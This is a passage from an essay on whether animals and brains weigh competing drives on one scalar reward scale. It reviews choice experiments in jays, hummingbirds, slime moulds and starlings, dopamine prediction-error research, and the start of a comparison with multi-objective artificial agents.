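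Having only one body also doesn't guarantee that an animal weighs its drives on a common scale. The animal has to choose between conflicting drives, but its choices may not fit any single ranking. Suppose a squirrel eats when it is hungry and thirsty, drinks when it is thirsty and frightened, and hides when it is frightened and hungry. These rules select one act for any two drives, but hunger beats thirst, thirst beats fear, and fear beats hunger. No set of numbers for the three drives could reproduce those choices.

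An organism can settle a contest between drives without a central decision-maker. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads out in search of food. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* explains that each part of the cell pulses, faster when it touches food and slower in harmful light, and affects the pulsing of the parts next to it. As a result, the cell flows one way or another without any part of it comparing the options. The review *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* also finds decision-like behaviour in pea plants and in the single-celled paramecium.

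Groups often settle competition between options through positive feedback. For instance, the more ants choose a nest site, the more others follow. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* calls this the key rule of thumb in collective decisions. It notes that house-hunting ants choose consistently in some situations where slime moulds do not, so decentralised competition can produce consistent or inconsistent choices.

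Food raises a slime mould's rate of pulsing and light lowers it, so the rate could be called a common currency. But it would be a scale of value only if the same food in the same light counted for the same amount whatever else was nearby. Whether animals have a common currency therefore depends on whether their choices are consistent.

### Trading comfort for play and food for safety

Cabanac tested this idea on people. Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes an experiment in which participants rated the pleasure of playing a video game, then rated how unpleasant it was to sit in a room while Cabanac cooled it. When he cooled the room during the game, they stopped playing as soon as their rating of the cold outweighed their rating of the game. In earlier work, he had found that rats would leave a warm nest stocked with ordinary food and cross air well below freezing to reach tastier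 food.

The game experiment is more informative because the ratings came from separate sessions and still predicted when people would stop. But people can rate almost anything on a scale when a researcher asks, so their ratings don't show that they use the scale otherwise. Cabanac concluded that pleasure lies behind "any, and I mean any, decision in our lives", but experiments with mild discomfort and a game are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

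Researchers use a method called titration to measure how animals trade food against danger. In 1989 Mark Abrahams and Lawrence Dill watched how guppies divided themselves between a safe feeder and one near a predator, and worked out how much extra food would make up for the danger. A fish with such a break-even point does not put safety strictly before food, at least over the range of risks tested.

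A single break-even point is weak evidence for a common scale, because any two things an animal will exchange have some exchange rate. Testing for a common scale requires a third thing, to check whether the exchange rates are consistent. If a dollar buys 0.9 euros and a euro buys 160 yen, a dollar should buy 144 yen. Any other rate means the three currencies don't share one measure of value.

### When the rates don't match

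Gray jays failed a test of this kind, and *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) cites the result, among others, as evidence of irrational choice in animals. Twelve wild jays in Ontario chose between raisins placed inside wire-mesh tubes. A bird deep inside a tube can't escape quickly, so a deeper raisin presumably seems more dangerous. The options were one raisin 28 cm into a tube, two at 42 cm, and three at 56 cm. Each bird made fifty choices for each pair of options.

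| Choice | Average share of choices for the safer option |
|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% |
| One raisin or three | 48% |

Bateson and colleagues describe a standard rule under which an animal chooses each option in proportion to its value. By that rule, the first row implies that one shallow raisin is worth about 2.4 times as much as two deeper ones, and the second row implies that those two are worth about 4.5 times as much as the three deepest. The shallow raisin should then be worth about 11 times as much as the three deepest, and the jays should choose it 92% of the time, but they chose it only about half the time.

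The jays' choices didn't form a full circle, though, because no bird showed a statistically significant preference for three raisins over one after correction for the number of tests. A bird might also have ranked the options consistently within each visit but differently between visits, for instance if it became more or less nervous. If it ranked one raisin above two on 71% of visits and two above three on 82%, both must have been true on at least 53% of visits, and on those visits it would also have ranked one above three. The observed figure was 48%, and the five-point gap could be chance. The result is strong evidence against fixed values for the three options but only weak evidence against a consistent ranking at each moment.

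Bateson and colleagues tested a different kind of inconsistency. If each option's value doesn't depend on the other options, adding a third option may draw choices away from the first two but can't make either of them more popular. Yet a third option sometimes does make one of the first two more popular with people. Shoppers torn between two products tend to move towards one of them when a seller adds a third that is clearly worse than that one but not clearly worse than the other.

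Sixteen wild rufous hummingbirds fed from artificial flowers. The target flowers held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution, and the competitor flowers held 45 microlitres of 30% solution. The researchers added a decoy with 10 microlitres at 35%, which was worse than the target in both volume and strength but worse than the competitor only in volume. The decoy increased the birds' preference for the competitor over the target. The researchers had expected it to favour the target, as it would with shoppers. Of the seven birds that chose one of the original flowers more often once the decoy was present, six chose the competitor more.

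The effect was larger in slime moulds. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered them a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture under bright light, which damages them. The moulds chose each about equally often. When a 1% mixture in the dark was added, about 80% went to the 3% mixture and about 20% to the 5% mixture, according to National Geographic. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith) also reports that adding an option changed the relative preference between the original two.

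*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces several kinds of inconsistent choice in a tiny worm to individual sensory neurons, where one option alters the response to another. This distortion happens before the worm could weigh the options against each other.

Many of these experiments test choices within a single drive. The volume and strength of nectar, for example, both matter to a hummingbird as energy. The experiments on jays and slime mould are better evidence about whether drives share a scale, because these organisms had to weigh food against danger.

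### Hungrier birds and vanishing options

An animal's change of preference is inconsistent only if its internal state, such as hunger, hasn't changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that animals, unlike people, can't be told what the options are and have to learn by trying them. An animal trained with a poor third option may therefore be hungrier than one trained without it.

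The researchers tested this with European starlings. One option gave a large portion of food after a long delay, and the other gave a smaller portion after a shorter delay. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The researchers also trained each bird with one of two decoys, both of which gave 0.25 units per second of delay. However, the birds also had to wait 60 seconds between trials, so portion size had a much larger effect on how much they ate over time. For example, 5 units after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4 seconds both give 0.5 units per second of delay, but they give 0.071 and 0.031 units per second when the 60 seconds are included. For the same reason, one decoy left the birds better fed than the other.

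The first experiment replaced the decoys with extra food in the amounts they would have supplied. Birds that received less extra food preferred the large portion more strongly. In the second experiment, six birds trained with the actual decoys showed the same tendency. Another six received additional food to make up the difference between the decoys, and their preferences didn't detectably change. Within each group, the birds' preference between the two main options was much the same whether or not a decoy was available when they chose.

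The starlings therefore behaved as if their preferences changed with hunger rather than with the options available. But the groups were small. The tendency in the uncorrected group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and a modest effect could easily go undetected in the six birds that showed none. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that bodily state explains every inconsistency.

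They apply their explanation to the hummingbirds. A bird that divided its visits equally between the two original flowers would take in about 87 joules per second of feeding, by a rough average of the rates that Bateson and colleagues calculated. A bird that made a fifth of its visits to the decoy would take in about 81. This might leave it slightly hungrier and more inclined to choose the richer flower, the competitor, as the birds in the experiment did. It has not yet been shown whether a shortfall of about 6% is enough to explain the result.

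In another experiment, jays that had already collected about 62 raisins took fewer risks for more food than jays that had collected about 25. This fits the proposed explanation well, since a bird with a large store has less to gain from another raisin. The experiment with three pairs of options fits it less well, because the jays' choices differed even when their income was almost the same. When they chose between two raisins and three, they took the safer option 82% of the time and gained about 2.2 raisins per visit. When they chose between one and three, they took the safer option 48% of the time and gained about 2.0. The order of the three tests also varied from bird to bird, so an earlier hoard can't account for the difference.

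McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that a forager whose only aim is to gain food as fast as possible can violate transitivity and respond to apparently irrelevant options, even if the animal itself does not change. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the two premises, that the options present now are a guide to those available soon and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

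In a simplified example, a squirrel has five minutes in a tree before a rival drives it off. A pine cone takes all five minutes to open and yields 11 units of energy. A single nut takes one minute and yields 4 units. Loose seeds yield 2 units a minute for as long as the squirrel stays.

- Offered the cone or the nut, it takes the cone, because 11 is more than 4.
- Offered the cone or the seeds, it takes the cone, because 11 is more than the 10 it would get from five minutes of seeds.
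- Offered all three, it takes the nut, because the nut followed by four minutes of seeds yields 12.

The squirrel prefers the cone to the seeds, yet it switches from the cone to the nut when the seeds are present. An observer who recorded only its first choices would call it irrational, although it maximises one number throughout. The economist Herbert Gintis made this point about McNamara and colleagues' result in remarks to *Nature*, which the Santa Fe Institute reported. In his view, such choices only appear to break the rules of rational choice, because the observer treats different options as the same. Here, the observer has failed to distinguish "the nut, with seeds to follow" from "the nut, with nothing to follow".

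This considerably weakens the behavioural case against scalar reward, because an agent with a scalar reward can produce the patterns that seemed to rule one out. It also brings back the risk that the theory could fit any possible choice, because an observer can redescribe the options after seeing the results. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the starlings' food supply directly and checking that preferences change with it. Nobody has run a comparable test for the jays in the experiment with three pairs of tubes.

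Consistent behaviour doesn't establish that an animal uses a common internal scale. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies ranked females from a varied set of inbred lines in a transitive order. The males fathered more offspring as a result, and the order largely held when the researchers impaired the males' vision or chemical senses. But these choices all involved a single drive, mating. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, worms pick between two foods as if they maximised utility. The paper notes that the theory doesn't require the nervous system to represent the foods, and that gut cells might be partly responsible for the choice. It also acknowledges that one of its tests had a high chance of finding utility maximisation where there was none.

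*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* examines a bias in which an animal, offered either its favourite food alone or the same food plus a less-liked one, fails to prefer the combination. The study found large differences between individuals. It argues that natural selection doesn't require coherent choices, and that apparently irrational ones may still serve fitness. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* models competition between decision-makers and finds that attitudes to risk which look poor for a single agent can succeed when many compete, though such attitudes are compatible with a scalar reward.

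### Three ways for drives to be incommensurable

Critics of scalar reward often call drives incommensurable, but the word has three meanings, and the evidence bears on them differently.

Drives differ in kind. Hunger, for example, responds to the body's energy, while fear responds to signs of danger. An animal can still trade food for safety, or safety for food, just as people can put prices on both bread and haircuts.

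The evidence suggests that the drives that researchers have tested are not strictly ranked, as they would be if a squirrel put safety before any amount of food. Guppies accept more danger for more food. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and others in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new, so neither hunger nor pain always came first. But the hunger was moderate and the shocks were survivable, and an animal close to death might behave differently.

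In the third sense, the animal can't compare two drives at all. The best-known argument that some human values are like this, or nearly so, is the small-improvement argument. The squirrel whose choice between a nut and a drink wasn't settled by a crumb was a simple case of it. Ruth Chang has developed the argument with an example about creative genius. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. If they were equally creative, a slightly more creative Michelangelo would rank above Mozart. But he would be just as hard to rank against Mozart as before, so the two are not equal, and neither is ahead.

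Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity, even if neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. A very bad painter is clearly less creative than Mozart, and if that painter improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one step could make him incomparable with Mozart. Chang therefore proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". A scalar can't represent parity or incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

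One objection is that we may not know which of the two was more creative. Another is that "more creative" is vague, like "bald", so some comparisons have no sharp answer. The second objection also applies to the argument from tiny steps, because arguments of that form go wrong with vague words. Removing one hair never seems to make anyone bald, even though removing all of them does.

The argument concerns judgements about which of two things is better, and we can observe only an animal's choices. An experiment could still copy the argument's structure. The jays chose one raisin at 28 cm about as often as three at 56 cm. A researcher could make the single raisin slightly larger, after checking that the birds choose the larger raisin when both lie at the same depth. If the even split reflected equal value, the birds should now choose the single raisin more often. If the split stayed even, the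 two original options would not have been equal in value.

The result would be hard to interpret. Animals spread their choices even between options that they clearly rank, so a small gain in value may change the split only slightly. With fifty choices per bird, a change of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Since none of the experiments described here included such a test, there is no behavioural evidence that animals' drives are on a par or beyond comparison. The argument is stronger for the items on the critics' list that only humans have, such as equality and autonomy, because people can say that they find two options hard to rank and that a small bonus doesn't make the choice easier.

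### Do drives set limits instead of amounts?

Hamidi and Deacon argue from evolution that at least some goals can't be compared. They distinguish an organism's ultimate goal, which is to persist and reproduce, from the bodily goals that serve it, such as keeping its temperature and acidity within bounds. In their view, an organism is either viable or not, and evolution doesn't maximise the ultimate goal beyond that. Evolution keeps producing new ways to be viable, each in its own niche, and nothing ranks them against one another. They borrow the remark that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers". Because neither is better, they conclude that the ultimate goal violates the completeness axiom.

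But completeness concerns the preferences of a single agent, and grass and grasshoppers are two kinds of organism. A grasshopper has to choose between leaves, which it may be able to rank perfectly well, but never between its own way of life and that of grass. Hamidi and Deacon try to extend their argument to a single agent by using theories in which patterns of activity in one brain multiply, vary and compete, so that something like evolution happens within a lifetime. If these theories are right, a single animal might have several goals with no ranking among them. However, Hamidi and Deacon present their argument as conceptual, and acknowledge that the oldest of these theories, the biologist Gerald Edelman's neural Darwinism, has won only limited acceptance.

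The pass mark is also an incomplete description of selection. Where food or territory is scarce, an animal that barely survives will leave fewer descendants than a neighbour that does better, and its lineage will dwindle. Hamidi and Deacon partly accept this, since they describe adaptation as driven by two processes, one that improves fitness and one that generates variety.

Their claim that a drive with a lethal limit works as a condition to meet is easier to test. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Such an animal should be indifferent to small differences in danger within that budget, and no amount of food should tempt it to exceed the budget.

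The jays, by contrast, went 56 cm into a tube for three raisins about half the time when the alternative was one raisin at 28 cm, so 42 cm can't have been beyond their limit. Yet on 71% of visits they chose one raisin at 28 cm over two at 42 cm. They seem to have become gradually less willing to enter a tube as the depth increased, even if the weight they gave to depth varied with the options. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that a bird never knows exactly where its limit lies and so keeps a margin of safety, which it gives up gradually as the reward grows. That is plausible, but gradually giving up safety for food is a trade-off, and a scalar reward can represent it.

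A real limit would show up differently in a titration. At lower levels of risk, the animal would readily switch to the dangerous feeder as the researcher added food there, but above a certain level it would not switch for any amount of food. To find that level, an experimenter would have to use far greater dangers than fetching a raisin from half a metre inside a tube, and test animals at different levels of hunger, since a starving animal may die by staying where it is safe.

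## Does the brain reduce its drives to one value signal?

Neuroscientists have looked inside the brain for a single value signal because behaviour alone can't show whether the brain merges its drives before it learns or only when it chooses. They have mostly studied dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence other neurons, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead.

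### Dopamine as a prediction error

An agent can learn by predicting its return and correcting the prediction when it turns out to be wrong. Let V(s) be the return it predicts from state s. If it moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, its reward prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive error raises V(s) because things went better than the agent predicted, and a negative error lowers it because they went worse.

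Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times, always one step before a sip of juice worth 1. At first the animal doesn't expect the juice, so the juice produces a prediction error of 1. If the animal corrects its prediction by half of each error, the value it gives the bell rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1.

| Event | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sip, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
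| Bell, after learning | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Expected sip, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected sip fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain follow this pattern. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that they respond to signs that a reward is coming, and to the reward itself only if it is unexpected.

A prediction error is different from a reward, however. The juice is worth 1 every time, but the error it produces falls from 1 to 0 as the animal learns to expect it. An animal that tried to maximise its errors would do better if it never learned to expect the juice. Two dopamine neurons might also signal different errors because they receive different rewards, or because they receive the same reward but different predictions. The animal would be learning from a vector reward only in the first case.

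Neuroscientists had good reasons to interpret dopamine as a scalar signal that the midbrain broadcasts to much of the brain. A fairly small number of dopamine neurons serve a large area. Each one branches through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions, and the dopamine it releases spreads beyond the release points. In early recordings, a large majority of the neurons responded to unexpected reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the response to prediction errors as rather stereotyped, with only one scalar parameter varying from neuron to neuron.

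Experiments on learning also suggested a single value signal. In an effect called blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that researchers add to the light, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. In some experiments, blocking occurred even when researchers replaced the outcome with a different one, as if the brain computed a single error in which various good or bad outcomes were interchangeable.

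### Sugar and electricity on one scale

Rats will press a lever frantically to stimulate a bundle of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, even if it means missing their only chance to eat that day. In *Competition and Summation Between Rewarding Effects of Sucrose and Lateral Hypothalamic Stimulation*, Conover and Shizgal (1994) used this effect to test whether rats could weigh an artificial reward against a natural one.

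A rat chose between two spouts. Touching one sent a squirt of strong sugar solution into its mouth through a tube, and touching the other delivered a train of electrical pulses to its brain. The solution drained out of the rat's stomach, so it was not filling. The researchers kept the sugar constant and varied the number of pulses.

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, describe a rat that worked for stimulation trains of 34 and 38 pulses when there was no sugar, but took the sugar instead when it was available. The rat cannot have been simply taking the stimulation whenever it exceeded a fixed threshold, because its choice depended on what else was on offer.

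The researchers next tested whether the two rewards would add up. They estimated that the rat liked 43 pulses as much as the sugar. They paired the sugar with a train of 43 pulses and offered the pair against stimulation alone. The rat had given up the sugar by itself for 48 pulses, but it gave up the pair only when offered 68. It therefore valued the pair more than the sugar alone, and the researchers could measure the difference in pulses.

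If value rose in proportion to the number of pulses and the two rewards added, the pair should have been worth about twice as much as the sugar, but 68 is well short of twice 48. Either the rewards didn't fully add or extra pulses brought diminishing returns. The experiment is good evidence that the rat combined the two rewards on one scale, but it doesn't establish the exact rule it used.

Shizgal and Conover then changed the rats' needs. When a drug depleted their sodium, the rats gave up effective trains of pulses for salt water, which they did not do when they had enough sodium. The depletion barely changed the value of the stimulation itself. In another test, they closed the drain so that the sugar solution collected in the stomach. One rat at first preferred stimulation plus sugar to the same stimulation alone, but lost that preference after half an hour and about 30 ml of solution.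 Two other rats came to prefer the stimulation alone, so adding sugar now reduced the total value.

The researchers conclude that the brain evaluates rewards in two stages. In the first, it still distinguishes sweet from salty, so a lack of sodium can raise the value of salt without raising the value of sugar. By the second, it has reduced each reward to a single quantity, and the electrical pulses act on that quantity directly. This would explain why a crude burst of current can reward a rat, because only the total amount of activity matters at that stage, not its pattern. Shizgal and Conover acknowledged that they still had to check whether a lack of sodium leaves the value of sugar unchanged.

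This arrangement closely resembles Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which many bodily variables determine one reward. But the rats did not have to weigh food against danger, and a brain might combine the values of sugar and salt into one signal while keeping that signal separate from fear.

### Food and money in the human brain

Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, looked for a common scale in people. Participants who had gone without food and water made risky choices for money, food and water, both inside and outside a brain scanner. Some choices offered two options of the same type, such as a small, certain amount of water or a chance of a larger amount. Others mixed the types, which let the researchers estimate each person's exchange rates between the rewards.

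They needed the exchange rates because a region can respond to two kinds of reward without putting them on one scale. If a person would pay three dollars for a snack, activity in a region that uses a common scale should rise as much for one snack as for three dollars. If activity instead rises by one unit for each extra dollar and one unit for each extra snack, it tracks both rewards but doesn't reflect their relative value to that person.

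Part of the hypothalamus mainly tracked the value of food, and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, mainly tracked the value of money. The striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked both, but only the latter represented them on a common scale that matched participants' choices. People who were cautious in gambles for money also tended to be cautious in gambles for food and water.

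*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions whether there is a common currency of value, reports similar findings for money and attractive faces. It also reports that the same regions track the pleasantness of smells and the beauty of natural scenes.

These results support the idea that people compare unlike rewards on one scale when they choose, but they are weaker evidence that the brain learns from a single reward. A scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so separate neurons for food and money could lie side by side and look like one signal. The prefrontal cortex might also combine the values only at the moment of choice, as a multi-objective agent does with its vector of values.

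*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes an experiment in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand activated the human orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, over the same range. The paper concludes that rewards share a scale but remain distinct, because the brain has to know which reward it is pursuing in order to act. Someone who knew only that an object had a value of 7 would not know whether to eat it or wear it. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, likewise report both specialised and general value signals.

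A brain needs to know what each reward is, whether or not it reduces its drives to one value signal. An agent with a scalar reward can keep that knowledge in its state or its world model and still learn from one number.

### One reward, many prediction errors

Dopamine neurons are less uniform than the broadcast theory suggested. Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded 303 of them in 20 mice that ran through a virtual maze. Towers appeared to the left and right as a mouse ran, and it received water if it turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it was facing, and others to towers on one side. When the water arrived, the neurons responded much more alike.

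As The Transmitter tells it, Engelhard took these confusing data to the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, whose first advice was to fit them to the usual prediction-error model. Daw, Engelhard and colleagues later revised the model. In the new version, different neurons receive predictions based on different features of the situation, such as position or the number of towers. With N channels, the error in channel i is

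δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Here Vᵢ is the part of the total prediction that comes from feature i. The errors from all channels add up to the ordinary prediction error. The table shows an invented case with two channels, no discounting and a drop of water worth 1.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before a tower appears | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prediction after it appears | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
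| Error when the tower appears | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Error if water then arrives | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Error if no water arrives | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The tower raises the error in one channel and lowers it in the other, but both errors are 0.5 higher when water arrives than when it doesn't. Engelhard's mice showed the same pattern, with varied responses during the run and similar responses to the reward.

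The researchers also tested whether the neurons that responded to towers were merely detecting them. The neurons responded much more strongly to towers on the side that was already ahead, which make a correct turn more likely, than to towers on the other side, which make it less likely. This is expected if the neurons signal part of a prediction error. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in another group of dopamine neurons. It describes these responses as consistent with the model, but also as possibly coming from a separate visual pathway.

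Hamidi and Deacon cite the feature-specific model as evidence against a scalar reward. The model does not support them, because the variety is in the features that the brain uses to predict reward, and every channel receives an equal share of the same scalar reward. The experiment also couldn't have revealed a vector reward for food, water and safety, because the mice earned only water.

Other theories give dopamine neurons different sensitivities to reward size. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A neuron that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles on a prediction of 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. From the two predictions together, the brain can infer that the reward is uncertain, which it could not infer from an average of 5. The neurons differ in how they learn, but both learn from the same reward.

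Neurons might also differ in how steeply they discount the future, so that each predicts a different return from the same rewards. If an animal averages predictions made with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, it values a reward of 2 now at 2 and a reward of 2.8 one step later at 1.96, so it takes the smaller one. If both are five steps further away, the smaller is worth 0.62 and the larger 0.77, so it prefers to wait for the larger, but it switches to the smaller as the rewards come closer. Such an animal still receives one number at each step, but it does not maximise a single fixed return. A spread of discount factors among neurons would therefore be a problem for the reward hypothesis if the animal's choices followed the average of their predictions, but it would not show that hunger and thirst need separate rewards.

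### Flavour, digestion, threat and habit

In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (2024), Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats expected. Extra drops produced an error in the predicted value, while a new flavour was meant to produce an error only in the predicted identity. Dopamine neurons fired more in both cases. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) discusses other evidence that the signal supports learning about more than value.

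If the two flavours were equally valuable, a purely scalar error should have been zero. Dopamine therefore seems to carry information that the original theory left out. But this information concerns what the animal predicts. An animal that knows which food to expect can revalue that food when its needs change. When thirsty, for example, it can avoid a place that offers salty food. A scalar agent with a model of the world would benefit from the same knowledge.

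Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that the signal that sustains learning about food arises inside the body during digestion, without the animal being aware of it. They build interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, into a revised theory of reinforcement learning in which rewards depend on internal states and goals. Hamidi and Deacon cite the paper for the claim that several independent bodily pathways supply reward signals upstream of dopamine.

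This could still be true even though the rats kept choosing sugar solution while it drained out of their stomachs. Their preference stayed stable for a 30-minute session, which shows that taste can act as a reward for that long, but not that it would keep its value for weeks if no energy ever followed. Taste could be a quick estimate that is later confirmed or adjusted according to the effects of digestion, much as Keramati and Gutkin suggest.

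Separate pathways mean that the brain has several sources of reward. But neither their number nor their position upstream of dopamine shows whether they converge before they affect learning.

Threat signals give critics of a single value signal a better case. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports that dopamine neurons in mammals variously respond to good events, bad events, both, novelty, threat or movement. Many of these groups send their signals to different parts of the striatum. The feature-specific model doesn't explain why regions differ in their responses to reward and punishment, as its developers acknowledge. If one region learns only from danger and another only from food, the animal has at least two reward signals.

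However, separate groups of neurons could still represent a single value scale. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so a brain might use one group for the positive half of the scale and another for the negative half. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that an unexpected meal leaves the threat neurons' errors unchanged, even when the animal's choices indicate that the meal makes up for the danger.

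*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of signal, the action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. If a mouse turns left after a certain sound and the prediction for that turn was 0.7, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the link between the sound and the turn becomes stronger. The mouse can form a habit this way just by repeating the action.

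This second learning rule uses no reward, so it isn't evidence for either a scalar or a vector reward. But it makes an animal's reward harder to infer from its behaviour, because a well-practised mouse may keep turning left out of habit after the turn is no longer rewarded.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original prediction-error theory "probably too simple". They discuss three difficulties: dopamine rises gradually as animals approach a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences which action an animal selects. They argue that a modified version of the theory can still account for these findings. None of the difficulties is by itself evidence of more than one reward.

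### The critics' claims about the brain

"Scalar reward is not enough" says that the brain has no plausible single objective. One of its arguments is that the exchange rate between drives shifts, including in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the value recorded for food rises with hunger and the value for drink rises with thirst.

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex as monkeys chose between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, they tired of one faster than the other and their choices shifted. The neurons' activity changed in line with those choices.

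A scalar reward that depends on the state of the body, such as Keramati and Gutkin's, predicts this shift. A neuron that encoded the same value for food before and after a large meal would be much harder to reconcile with their theory.

The critics also argue that chemicals other than dopamine, such as oxytocin and serotonin, contribute to pleasure, attachment and motivation. They take this as a sign that evolution built several objectives into the brain. However, the number of chemicals is weak evidence for the number of rewards, because several chemicals can affect the same signal and a single chemical can carry more than one. The critics also concede that these chemicals may ultimately depend on the dopamine system for their power to motivate, which would support the case for a single reward.

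The critics borrow a third argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who distinguishes three kinds of brief dopamine signal. The first is a prediction error for basic goals that concern the whole animal. The second is a prediction error for carrying out movements, and the third supplies a circuit with the correct answer after the fact. The third kind involves a different learning rule. The second might involve additional rewards, but these would apply to parts of the brain rather than the whole animal. A circuit could receive a reward for a smooth grasp while the animal pursued a single goal, just as a firm that maximises profit can pay its drivers for punctuality. The dispute is over whether the first kind contains one reward or several, and Byrnes's classification does not settle it.

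Finally, the critics argue that even a single dopamine signal would not support the other side, because it would be "hard-coded to achieve multiple objectives". In their view, a single signal that rises with food, water and company still serves several objectives.

That is a reasonable way to describe such a brain, but Silver and colleagues could accept all of it. They allow a scalar reward to combine several objectives, so a brain that learned from this number would fit their proposal. The argument also means that no discovery about dopamine could count against the critics' position, because either one signal or many would count as many objectives. Defenders of scalar reward can avoid refutation in a similar way, by supposing that any separate signals must merge somewhere further on.

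### A test that could separate the two views

The scalar and vector views do make different predictions about what the brain's learning systems receive. The scalar view predicts that hunger and thirst merge into one signal before they can affect learning, while the vector view predicts that each can affect learning separately.

Researchers could test this by extending Takahashi and colleagues' method from flavours to needs. They would train rats that are both hungry and thirsty to expect food after one sound and water after another, and adjust the amounts until the rats chose each equally often. Then they would occasionally deliver the other reward instead of the expected one while recording from dopamine neurons in many regions.

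| What the neurons signal | Water replaces food | Food replaces water |
|---|---|---|
| Error in one merged value | No change | No change |
| Error in the identity of the reward | Rise | Rise |
| Error in a separate food reward | Fall | Rise |
| Error in a separate water reward | Rise | Fall |

An identity signal could exist alongside either a scalar or a vector reward, so a rise in both cases would not show which one the brain uses. Neurons whose activity changed in opposite directions would be much better evidence for a vector. The researchers would then have to interfere with the supposed water neurons. If the rats stopped learning about water but went on learning normally about food, the brain would be using the two signals as separate rewards.

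A negative result would be less conclusive, because the separate signals might not involve dopamine or might lie in a region that nobody recorded. A positive result would show how the rat learns, but a single scalar reward could still describe its choices if the rat always combined its separate predictions by the same weighted sum.

Food and water are also the easy case for a single value signal, since both repair the body and an animal regularly needs to trade one for the other. The experiment would be more revealing with food and safety, because the reports of separate threat neurons are the best evidence for the vector view. The researchers would have to replace an expected meal with relief from danger that the rats valued equally, and check that the rats still valued the two equally as they became less hungry and less afraid.

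## Do artificial agents do better when their objectives are kept apart?

Engineers can build artificial agents that merge their drives early and others that merge them late, then compare the two, whereas nobody can rewire an animal such as a squirrel to change when its drives merge. These comparisons can show how well each kind of agent learns and copes with change, and how easily people can correct it, but they can't settle what a scalar reward can express.

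### A car that prepares for dearer fuel

*Scalar reward is not enough* gives the example of a self-driving car whose single reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, engineers have to change the reward and retrain the car. In the paper's alternative, the car has a vector reward and learns good policies for many weightings in advance, which researchers call multi-policy learning. When the price rises, the car changes the weighting and switches to a policy it has already learned.

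In an invented example, the car has learned three ways to drive the same route, and each minute of travel costs its owner 0.5.

| Driving style | Minutes | Litres | Total cost at 1 per litre | At 2 per litre | At 5 per litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 6 | 21 | 27 | 45 |
| Moderate | 36 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 38 |
| Slow | 45 | 3 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 37.5 |

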